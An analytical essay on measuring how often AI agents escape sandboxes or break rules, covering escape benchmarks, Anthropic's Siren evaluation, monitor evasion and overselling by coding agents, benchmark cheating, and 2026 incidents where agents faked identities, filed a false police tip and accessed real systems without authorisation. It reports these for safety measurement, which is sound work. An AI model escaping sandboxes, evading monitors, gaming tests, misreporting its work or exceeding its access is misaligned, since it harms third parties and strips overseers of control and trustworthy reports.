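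Real sandboxes have gaps, usually because someone misconfigured them or didn't install an update. Anthropic notes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, and that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to get a job done. The difference between an agent's ability to escape (capability) and its tendency to do so unasked (propensity) is therefore important. An agent might escape every time it is told to but never unasked, or it might have modest skill and still go through every easy gap it finds.

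### Escaping on instruction

The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists six benchmarks of escape and related behaviour, including SandboxEscapeBench, a pure capability test. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks. In each, the agent works in a container, a common type of sandbox that shares the core of the operating system with the machine it runs on. The researchers gave every container a known weakness and put it inside a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer, so an agent that gets out is still isolated. A run succeeds only if the agent submits a short secret text stored in the virtual machine. The agent is told that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness is present.

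Each model attempted each task five times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 percent. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, succeeded in 18 and 16 percent. Security experts had rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need. The large models did well at levels 1 and 2, which would take a professional under half an hour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 percent of runs at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5.

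Marchand and colleagues give GPT-5's overall rate a 95 percent interval of 40 to 60 percent, calculated as if the 90 runs were independent. If ρ, the correlation between runs of the same task, were 0.5, the design effect would be 3, and the margin of error for sandbox weaknesses in general would be about 18 percentage points instead of 10. For these 18 tasks alone, the published interval is slightly too wide.

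A capability test also works only if the model tries. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27 percent of runs, far fewer than the older GPT-5. It refused four of the 18 tasks at the outset, and in 92 percent of its failed runs it gave up before its tokens ran out, while Opus 4.5 never gave up early. Marchand and colleagues suggest that newer training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, but unwillingness may also explain part of its low score, so 27 percent is best read as a minimum for what it could do.

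Success rates also rose with larger budgets, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. Many runs cost only about a dollar, so a zero at one budget is weak evidence that a determined attempt would fail. Within about two months of the benchmark's release, the researchers gave newer models up to 100 million tokens per run, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in five attempts on every task, including those at levels 4 and 5, where the earlier success rates were zero.

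They compare that 100 percent with 56 percent for Opus 4.5, but only the 56 percent is a share of runs. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, so if it did the same 90 runs, its rate per run was about 84 percent. In all 14 failures, the agent crashed its own sandbox during an attempt. The benchmark counts a crash as a failure because a crash in real use would attract attention and stop the agent. A leak rate would count each of those crashes as an attempted breach.

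The models also found four ways out of the sandbox that the designers had not intended. The designers closed them and read the records of successful escapes to look for others. A sandbox with one deliberate gap may also have several accidental ones, and a tester who watches only the deliberate gap will miss breaches through the others.

### How Siren works

Once a model can escape every container in a test set, the set can no longer show how dangerous the next model is. It matters more whether a model escapes when nobody has asked it to. Anthropic built an evaluation called Siren to measure this in its own models. Siren gives a model routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help it finish (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*).

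*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes 26 weakened sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines. The help outside the sandbox may be a file, a login credential or a simulated internet service. The task text can add urgency or ask for a thorough search, but it never tells the model to leave the sandbox or permits the model to use anything outside. A hardened outer sandbox surrounds the weak one, so a model that escapes the weak one still can't reach a real system. The outer sandbox is a practical precaution, because Mythos 5 had affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a British cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

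Combining the sandboxes, tasks, baits and wordings produces more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) lists the six models tested on them: Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5. All six ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

Siren grades behaviour in three stages: reaching outside the sandbox, using what is found there, and misaligned use, which means using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. In a hypothetical example, an agent has to find out why a nightly backup fails, and an administrator's password lies in a folder outside the sandbox. The agent reaches the first stage if it accesses the folder or tries to, and the second if it logs in with the password. Logging in might be defensible if the instructions gave the agent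 full charge of the machine and everything on it. Without such instructions, it would count as misaligned use.

Every run that reaches a later stage has also passed through the earlier ones, so the stages fit the definition of a graded leak rate. L(1) is the share of runs that reach outside the sandbox, L(2) is the share that use what is there, and L(3) is the share that use it in a misaligned way.

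The lowest stage needs careful interpretation because it combines failed and successful attempts, which many other severity scales separate. It also counts crossings of a boundary that the agent may have had to infer, since the standard scenarios don't state the sandbox's limits. An agent exploring for a legitimate reason can leave the sandbox through a gap without realising it. To address this, the misaligned-use stage depends on what the task could reasonably have permitted, but a person or model has to judge that.

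### The rates at each stage

杨 and Faisal give the following rates. The minimums in the top row follow from the definitions, because a model cannot misuse outside material without first reaching it.

| | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached outside | At least 25.8% | At least 12.7% | 21 to 32% |
| Misaligned use | 25.8% | 12.7% | 0.6 to 1.6% |
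| Misaligned use with all mitigations | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The four newest models differ from Mythos 5 mainly in what they do after reaching outside the sandbox. They went on to misaligned use in only about 2 to 8 percent of the runs in which they reached outside. The share for Mythos 5 was 26 percent if it reached outside in every run, and higher if it did not.

A separate Anthropic evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios measured how often models used outside material. Faisal gives rates of 39 percent for Mythos 5, 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 5.1 percent for Sonnet 5.5. The drop from Mythos 5 to the other models is about as steep as in Siren, so Siren's result is unlikely to come from a quirk of its scenarios. But both evaluations come from the same developer and may rest on the same assumptions about which baits tempt an agent and which actions count as prohibited.

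Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better. 杨 reports that the company's researchers think training the models to respect boundaries contributed, both through examples to imitate and through practice environments with rewards. If those environments resembled Siren, the improvement could be smaller in situations that look different. The models might also have recognised that they were being tested, a possibility that O'Rahilly and Kaviani examine.

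The 25.8 percent for Mythos 5 would have a margin of about 2 points if the 1,700 runs per model were independent. They may not be, because the scenarios share 26 sandboxes, about 65 to each, and an agent that overlooks the gap in one scenario may overlook it in others that use the same sandbox. Even a correlation of 0.05 within sandboxes would give a design effect of about 4.2 and double the margin. The falls from 25.8 to 12.7 percent and then to 1.6 percent or less are too large for this to explain. The difference between 0.6 and 1.6 percent, or roughly 10 and 27 runs, has a margin of about 0.7 points if the runs are independent and 1.4 points with the design effect, so these figures are not a sound basis for ranking the four newest models.

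Grading errors could make the comparison even less reliable. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean runs would add about 17 false cases per model, as many as the newest models' total counts. The same error rate would hardly change the result for Mythos 5, which had about 440 cases.

A low rate might also come from lack of skill, since an agent can't go through a gap it never notices. Marchand and colleagues found that telling Opus 4.5 which weakness was present roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, so finding the gap was a large part of the difficulty. Siren limits this problem by making its sandboxes weak and by counting failed attempts. Rerunning the same 26 sandboxes with an order to escape would show how many scenarios gave each model a real opportunity. Caldwell and colleagues make a similar comparison in ScopeBench, with and without limits. This check matters most for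 Haiku 5.5, the smallest model.

### What a single verdict would hide

If a tester failed any model that reached outside its sandbox, all six models would fail, and the newest ones would do so in roughly 360 to 540 scenarios. The result would not show that misaligned use fell from 25.8 percent to less than 2 percent, so a developer whose training achieved that drop would get no credit for it. The result would also give a company no reason to replace Mythos 5 with a newer model.

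A verdict based on misaligned use can err in the other direction. In a test of 20 randomly drawn scenarios, a model with a misaligned-use rate of 0.6 percent has an 89 percent chance of showing no misaligned use, and one with a rate of 1.6 percent has a 72 percent chance. The model would then pass, although it had probably reached outside the sandbox in about four to six of the 20 runs. With all 1,700 scenarios, the same rule would fail every model, because even a rate of 0.6 percent means about ten cases of misaligned use.

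InternetUA's *Anthropic створила пастку для ШІ-агентів, щоб перевірити їхню схильність порушувати правила* (2026), a news article about Siren, reports that the newest models gave in to the provocation in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent of runs. That is the rate of misaligned use. The article omits the rate at which the models reached outside the sandbox, which was 21 to 32 percent, so its readers would probably conclude that these models almost never leave a sandbox.

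The most important stage depends on what is outside the sandbox. If the sandbox runs on a machine that also holds medical records, an agent that opens the wrong folder has already seen data it shouldn't have, whatever it does next, so the machine's operator should set a limit on L(1). If the only things outside are harmless system files and one powerful password, L(3) better indicates the damage. A developer can't know which situation its customers are in, which is a strong reason to publish L for every stage.

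Anthropic appears to use Siren as a source of information. Faisal describes it as one of the checks new models must pass before release, but O'Rahilly and Kaviani say only that it helps the company identify worrying behaviour and decide what to address. A low rate of misaligned use in Siren therefore doesn't mean a model has met a published safety limit.

### What made agents stay inside

The wording of the task had a large effect, mainly through instructions about the scope of the job. Faisal reports that removing the passages that put the model in charge of its whole machine or asked it to search exhaustively and report on the search lowered the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 points.

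This weakens the idea that stress drives agents out of their sandboxes. A model with broad authority over a machine has some reason to think its task covers the whole machine, and one that must list everything it checked has a reason to look further. In some cases, models probably reached outside the sandbox because they misjudged how far the task extended.

Stating the limits in the system prompt helped most. Anthropic added text that named the type of sandbox and gave six rules, one of which told the model to stop and say so if the task needed something it hadn't received. The rate of reaching outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96 percent, depending on the model. These are relative reductions, so a rate of 30 percent would fall to between 1 and 10 percent.

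杨 puts the remaining rate for the four newest models at about 2 percent or lower. Reaching that level from their original rates of 21 to 32 percent takes a cut of roughly 90 percent or more, so the smallest cut, 68 percent, must belong to Mythos 5 or 5.1. The rules therefore worked least well on one of the two models that most needed them. The rules also changed what the test measures. A model no longer has to work out where the boundary is, and reaching outside clearly breaches a written constraint. This makes the 2 percent easier to interpret than the original 21 to 32 percent.

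A second mitigation gave the model a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, as an alternative to exploiting them or abandoning the task. This lowered the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* had nobody available to approve an exception. A reporting tool might have prevented some of their breaches, but nobody has tested this.

The third mitigation, auto mode, checks an agent's commands before they run to see whether they match what the user wants. Unlike the rules and the reporting tool, it can stop an action after the model has chosen it.

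With all three in place, the models reached outside in 0 to 3.7 percent of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 percent in Mythos 5. In about 1,700 runs, 0.1 percent is one or two cases, too few to show that Mythos 5 was still worse than the others.

The zeros don't rule out some misaligned use. If each model ran once on each of 1,700 scenarios and the runs were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of misaligned use would be 0.18 percent by the rule of three. With the design effect of 4.2, the test would be equivalent to about 400 independent runs and the bound would be about 0.7 percent. In the extreme case where all scenarios within each sandbox have the same outcome, the effective sample size is 26, the number of sandboxes, and the bound is 11 percent. Pooling the five models wouldn't give 8,500 independent runs, because every model faced the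 same scenarios.

All these bounds assume that Anthropic did not adjust the mitigations to fit the test. O’Rahilly and Kaviani say they used Siren both to tune auto mode and to test it. If the final rates come from the same scenarios as the tuning, they will look somewhat better than the rates on new scenarios. Anthropic could check for this by building a few sandboxes that it does not use for tuning and publishing those results separately.

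Anthropic also designed the scenarios, set the standard for reasonable use, trained the models and chose what to publish. It published the 25.8 percent figure for Mythos 5, which is some evidence that it did not select only flattering results. An outside group would still be better placed to judge borderline cases between use and misaligned use, where a lenient reading could halve a rate of 1 percent.

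According to Faisal, Anthropic concludes that clear rules restrain agents more than any technical barrier does. Siren can't support this conclusion, because every sandbox it tested had a deliberate gap. 杨 reports that Anthropic is more cautious, saying that the mitigations do not replace configuring a sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws, and that the rates are not probabilities for real use. Even with all three mitigations, at least one model reached outside the sandbox in 3.7 percent of scenarios, or about 60 in 1,700. A properly closed sandbox might have stopped most of those attempts.

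## Breaches found in ordinary use and in evaluation logs

Some researchers and developers search logs of ordinary use, or of evaluations run for another purpose, for breaches. They want to find out how often agents go past their limits at work, which Siren's rates don't show. The tasks in ordinary use are real, so a model is less likely to behave well merely because it recognises a test.

Ordinary use can also produce far more data than an experiment. Few testers can complete the millions of breach-free runs needed to show that a breach rate is below one in a million, but the staff of a large AI company can generate millions of model responses in the course of their work.

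The main weakness is the lack of a control group. Nobody assigned the tasks, rules or models at random, so a difference between two groups of logs can have many causes. The number of opportunities for a breach is usually unknown too. The refund shop could count the requests above $200 in its live records, but no log lists every chance a coding agent had to skip a check or change the wrong file. It is also hard to measure how many breaches the grader misses. There were no public records of realistic agent work with known answers, a gap that *MALT* (2025) tries to fill with 10,919 labelled agent transcripts.

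### Coding agents at work

The most direct study of breaches in ordinary use is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), by the research organisation Transluce. It examined about 8,600 sessions, each a conversation between a developer and a coding agent. About 3,700 came from Transluce's internal use and about 5,000 from SWE-chat, a public collection. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-chat as public logs from GitHub developers who used a particular logging tool and opted in between January and April 2026.

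Transluce looked for monitor evasion and overselling. In monitor evasion, the agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for example by skipping a required review or loosening a test until it passes. In overselling, the agent leads the user to believe that the work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. Monitor evasion is closer to a breach, since overselling is dishonest but often breaks no stated rule.

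A language model, Claude Opus 5, graded each session using a written rubric. It marked a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. A bypass counted even if the agent disclosed or later reversed it, but not if the user had knowingly authorised it. While refining the rubric, Transluce had a second model argue against the severe verdicts and reviewed the disagreements.

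| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, any | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, any | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The rate of around 2 percent that Transluce's summary gives for each severe behaviour is from the SWE-chat sample only. Pooling the two samples would give about 1.1 percent. Neither figure describes coding agents in general, since monitor evasion was about 20 times as common in one sample as in the other.

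Differences in opportunity probably explain part of that gap. Monitor evasion can occur only in a session with a required check, and many sessions have none. One developer accounted for 41 of the severe cases in SWE-chat, almost half, possibly because that developer's projects had explicit review rules. Without those sessions, the rate would fall by about 0.8 percentage points, to a little over 1 percent. That change is about twice the margin of error, which would be about 0.4 points if the 4,990 sessions were independent.

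The sample is also limited to people willing to publish their sessions. Tang and colleagues note that such data over-represent early adopters and leave out private and company projects. Claude Opus 4.6 produced almost 80 percent of the SWE-chat sessions, so the rates mostly describe one model, which Anthropic has since superseded. Opus 4.6 evaded monitoring in 16 percent of its sessions and Opus 4.5 in 6 percent, but Transluce warns against comparing models because developers use them for different tasks.

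Grading errors could make the rates too high or too low. The rubric treats doubtful cases as not severe, and Transluce found it hard to detect lies by omission, so the severe rate may be too low. But Transluce gives no error rates for its judge, and if the judge wrongly marked 1 percent of harmless sessions as severe, those errors would account for about half of the severe cases. It was also sometimes unclear whether the user had consented. One agent repeatedly overrode the protection on a project's main code, and the user simply asked it to commit more changes.

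The 1.9 percent also doesn't measure how often harm occurred, because flagrantly ignoring a rule could count as severe even if the agent's work never left the developer's computer. Agents often justified skipping a check by saying that doing so was "pragmatic" or that the change was minor. Some had acknowledged the rule first, as had most of the agents that broke rules in *Unfinished-Bench*.

Tang and colleagues instead used developers' complaints to find breaches. Their 20,574 sessions included 5,785 from SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap. A language model picked out 29,896 episodes in which a developer seemed to correct or object to what the agent did, and a second pass kept 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and accepted 93 percent. In 38 percent of the episodes, the agent had violated an explicit constraint, though sometimes a trivial one, such as a request to stop asking for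 confirmation.

The 38 percent is a share of complaints, not a leak rate, and one can be higher where the other is lower. Constraint violations made up 49 percent of episodes when developers used an agent from the command line and 32 percent when they used one inside a code editor. Tang and colleagues conclude that command-line sessions are more prone to violations. But those sessions had fewer episodes of any kind, 0.051 per developer message compared with 0.132 in editors. Multiplying the figures gives roughly 2.5 violations per 100 messages on the command line and 4.2 in editors. Their finding that violations are a growing share of episodes also doesn't show that violations became more frequent, because the overall rate of episodes fell over the same period.

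In 90.5 percent of the 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and another 8.4 percent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly after the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. The count of 11 is uncertain because the model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64 percent of the time.

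Episodes also tended to recur within projects. A session had a 52 percent chance of containing at least one episode if the previous session in the same project had contained one, and a 34 percent chance if it had not. That implies a correlation of about 0.18 between neighbouring sessions. If every pair of sessions in a project were this correlated, and every project had the average of about 13 sessions, the design effect would be about 3.

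Counting developers' complaints misses every breach that a developer overlooked or fixed without complaining. A model that reads the whole session can find some of those breaches, but it will also count actions that the developer didn't mind. Using both methods on the same sessions would show how much their results differ.

### Cheating in evaluation logs

Old evaluation logs are useful for a different reason. The tasks are artificial, but most were written to measure skill, not to tempt an agent into breaking a rule. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, built an AI tool to search its past transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report what it found:

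| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Looked up answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

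These figures are lower bounds because they include only the cheating that the search uncovered. They also cover only runs in which cheating produced a successful solution, so the share of runs in which an agent tried to cheat could be much higher. The high figure for CVE-Bench is probably due more to its scoring than to the agents, since the scoring accepted a crashed server as a success.

An experiment can estimate the effect of cheating without detecting each case. NIST describes how Scale AI, a company that tests models, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When its researchers blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent. Some of that drop could be because the models also lost legitimate help from the site, but the comparison includes lookups that a log search can miss.

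CAISI defines cheating by what the evaluator intended to measure, regardless of whether the prompt prohibited the shortcut or the model understood that it was unwelcome. NIST's reason is that a shortcut makes the score misleading either way, and penalises models that follow the spirit of the task. The definition is sensible for checking a benchmark, but the resulting rates are not leak rates. They can include actions that broke no rule, such as searching the internet when the instructions didn't forbid it, and they leave out rule-breaking that didn't improve the score. To get a leak rate from the same logs, CAISI would have to record whether the instructions prohibited each action.

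### Developers' monitoring of their own agents

Developers hold the largest collections of logs. Anthropic runs an automated monitor over its internal use of new models and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany them. In the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic says that attempts to get around restrictions appeared in less than 0.01 percent of completions, and that clear dishonesty and unauthorised data transfers each appeared in less than 0.0002 percent. A completion is a single response, and one run can contain hundreds. Attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked the access it needed or when an outage or bug blocked its work, which fits Jha and colleagues' finding that ordinary errors lead to unsafe behaviour.

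Later cards give the same ceiling. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic puts the rate below 0.01 percent of monitored completions and calls it comparable to Mythos 5's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, also gives less than 0.01 percent. Readers can't tell from these figures whether the models are improving, because 0.009 percent and 0.0001 percent are both below the ceiling. Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1's rate is probably lower than Mythos 5's. Publishing the numbers of flagged and monitored completions would let others check this.

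The September figure also mixes ordinary use with evaluation transcripts, and most completions probably give the model little reason to get around a restriction. The rate per completion is therefore a poor guide to what a model does when it meets an obstacle. In a separate test in the same card, Anthropic gave its models computer tasks behind a login screen without supplying a password. Every production model tried to guess the login details in every run.

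Breach rates measured in training differ greatly depending on whether a developer counts attempts or successes. Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. The gap was far wider for Mythos 5.1. A classifier flagged attempts to get answers from outside the task in roughly 20 percent of episodes in one group of training environments, while cheating that earned a reward occurred in about 0.06 percent of episodes in a large family of coding environments. The two groups of environments may not be the same, and Anthropic cautions that whether an attempt is bad often depends on the context.

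Outside testers sometimes catch breaches that the developer has not. A partner of Anthropic saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older logs and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity, and the models did not hide what they were doing.

In a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI says that several monitors, including older models, check every run, and that the main problem it sees is an obsession with completing the task. This matches Anthropic's description of models that work around restrictions to finish a job, but OpenAI's account doesn't include a rate, so it doesn't show which company's agents do this more often.

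### From completions to runs

A rate of 0.01 percent per completion sounds negligible next to Transluce's 1.9 percent of sessions, but the two have different denominators. If a share r of completions contains a breach, runs have m completions on average, and each affected run contains c such completions on average, then the share of runs affected is

m × r / c.

When r is 0.01 percent, m is 100 and each affected run contains one breach, 1 percent of runs are affected. If breaches are independent, the figure is 0.995 percent (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰). If they cluster, with ten in each affected run, it is 0.1 percent. An affected run must contain at least one breach, so c is never below 1, and at this rate at most 1 percent of runs can be affected when runs average 100 completions. The maximum is 10 percent when they average 1,000.

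Some clustering is likely, because an agent that meets a broken permission check may try several ways round it in a row.

This conversion can be done roughly for SWE-chat. Tang and colleagues cite about 6,000 sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. If each tool call took one completion, Anthropic's ceiling of 0.01 percent of completions would correspond to at most 0.6 percent of such sessions. Transluce's rate of severe monitor evasion is about three times that converted ceiling, compared with 190 times the original one. The remaining threefold gap could come from differences in users, models, detectors or definitions of a breach, and it is much smaller than the gap between Transluce's own two samples.

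### Unintended actions on real websites

Some reports describe cases without giving a rate. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed earlier that year.

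On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness report about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Its job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned the homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

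Whether this was a breach depends on how broadly a grader reads "destructive". A grader who applied the rules literally might pass the run, but one who followed the evaluator's intent, as CAISI does, would flag it. The harm was small because the police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it.

Detecting the action took much longer than the action itself. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. In August, Anthropic had acknowledged that it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the fact. Targeted searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed one that the company's first scan for such incidents had missed.

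Reviewing a random sample is a reasonable way to estimate how common a behaviour is, but it is likely to miss rare cases. If five transcripts in a million contain a false police report, a reviewer who reads a random 1 percent has a 95 percent chance of seeing none of them. From those 10,000 clean transcripts, the reviewer could correctly put an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the rate, but all five reports would still have gone to the police. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

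## Incidents and attempts to reproduce them

An incident report describes a breach that somebody noticed. It can prove that a breach is possible, but it rarely shows how often breaches happen, because readers usually don't know how many runs occurred without one. Two sets of incidents from 2026 are more useful than most for estimating frequency, because the organisations involved also published how many runs they had examined.

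### Ten runs, nineteen actions

Between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took harmful actions against real people and organisations. Their task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report* gives these counts for seven models:

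| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall rate of 8 percent depends on how AISI divided the runs among the models, and it doesn't match any single model's rate. If Mythos 5 had done all 122 runs, about 26 would probably have contained an unsanctioned action. The other five models had no runs with unsanctioned actions, but this is weak evidence that their true rates are low. If they shared the 44 runs equally, each did about nine, and nine runs without an unsanctioned action are compatible with a true rate of up to 28 percent.

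The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, so dividing actions by runs, which gives 16 percent, overstates the share of runs affected. AISI says that the 19 were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. If Mythos 5's 17 actions had been spread randomly across its 43 runs, they would have occurred in about 14 of them, not nine. An agent that has invented an identity will probably go on to use it, so the second action is weak evidence of how likely agents are to take the first. The count also depends on whether a reviewer treats five messages to one person as one action or five. The number of runs is therefore a better measure of how often agents took such actions, though the number of actions gives a rough idea of how far they went.

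The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with directions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The 95 percent Wilson interval for Mythos 5, 11 to 35 percent, is therefore too narrow. If some of the nine runs went wrong only because of what an earlier agent had left behind, the rate for an agent starting afresh is also below 21 percent. All the runs were attempts at essentially one challenge, so they provide little evidence about other tasks.

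Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) study the summer's incidents in *Deviant Machines* and distinguish a single action, a run, an incident (one documented departure from a norm by an agent or a coordinated group) and a "complex" of incidents that share an organisation and an environment. AISI's whole evaluation is one complex. Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that the public record cannot be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

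### Which actions broke a rule

AISI calls the actions "unsanctioned", meaning that they went beyond the intended scope of the test, which is a broader category than breaches of a stated constraint. AISI had opened internet access so that agents could download tools, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. A count based only on the instructions might therefore be zero instead of 19. GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed that some actions also violated its terms of service.

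No agent tried to break out of its sandbox in any of the 122 runs. A test that counted only escapes would therefore have recorded zero, although the agents' conduct was worse than many escapes that such a test would count. Anthropic notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests at the time and no longer is.

Faulty prompts also make the count harder to interpret. In a number of runs, a configuration mistake led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. Those runs effectively tested a different scenario, closer to the impossible tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. The mistake only partly explains the behavior, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. But the count of 9 in 43 includes both kinds of run. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 43 prompts were faulty and that seven of the nine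 bad runs had faulty prompts. The rate would then be 35 percent with a faulty prompt and 9 percent with a correct one, and only the second rate would describe the test that AISI meant to run.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

### Searching the archive

After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, Anthropic began to search its old cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents in six runs, out of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In each incident, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems while attempting a hacking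 exercise.

The prompts in these exercises told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The prompts set no limits on where the model could search, so the agents broke no written prohibition, although their actions contradicted the false description of their environment. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents.

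In August, while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found more transcripts of runs with internet access, which its first search had left out. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to security. A first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then read them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

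The rate fell from about 4 in 100,000 in the first search (six in 141,006) to about 1.5 in 100 million in the second (seven in 481 million). That is almost 3,000 times lower, even though the count rose. Most of the added transcripts probably offered little opportunity for this kind of breach, and the models had not become any safer between the two searches. Dividing all seven runs by the original 141,006 would also be wrong, because the seventh came from outside that set.

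The second search may have missed incidents, because its sensitivity (the share of real incidents it would find) is uncertain. It found all four known incidents, but that result is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47 percent at 95 percent confidence, and the searchers already knew what those incidents looked like. An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a model that reads the transcript. When Anthropic tried one of its regular monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the agent's reasoning described everything as a simulation. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

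The seven runs may represent fewer than seven independent events. Four were runs of one exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its fictional target. In that company's system, the agent found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to other transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. AISI has scanned about 40,000 of its own past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

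### How 4 in 100,000 and 82 percent can both be right

Anthropic also simulated the circumstances of the incidents. A language model acting as an automated auditor gave each model a hacking exercise on a simulated internet, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 percent of 150 runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

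The archive and the simulation answer different questions. Let B be a severe breach and S the dangerous situation, in which the agent can reach outside systems and cannot finish its task by permitted means. Then

P(B) = P(S) × P(B given S) + P(not S) × P(B given not S).

The left side is the marginal rate, the average over all runs. P(B given S) is the conditional rate. If breaches almost never happen outside S, the marginal rate is roughly the conditional rate multiplied by how often S occurs. A marginal rate of 4 in 100,000 is consistent with a conditional rate of 82 percent if about one run in 19,000 is in the dangerous situation, or about seven of the 141,006 runs.

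That calculation shows only that the two figures are compatible. Mythos 5 accounted for only one of the six runs. Opus 4.7 accounted for four, and it took a severely harmful action in 22 percent of its simulated runs. At that rate, four breaches would correspond to about 18 dangerous runs. Nobody has counted the actual number, and the simulation differs from all of the original exercises.

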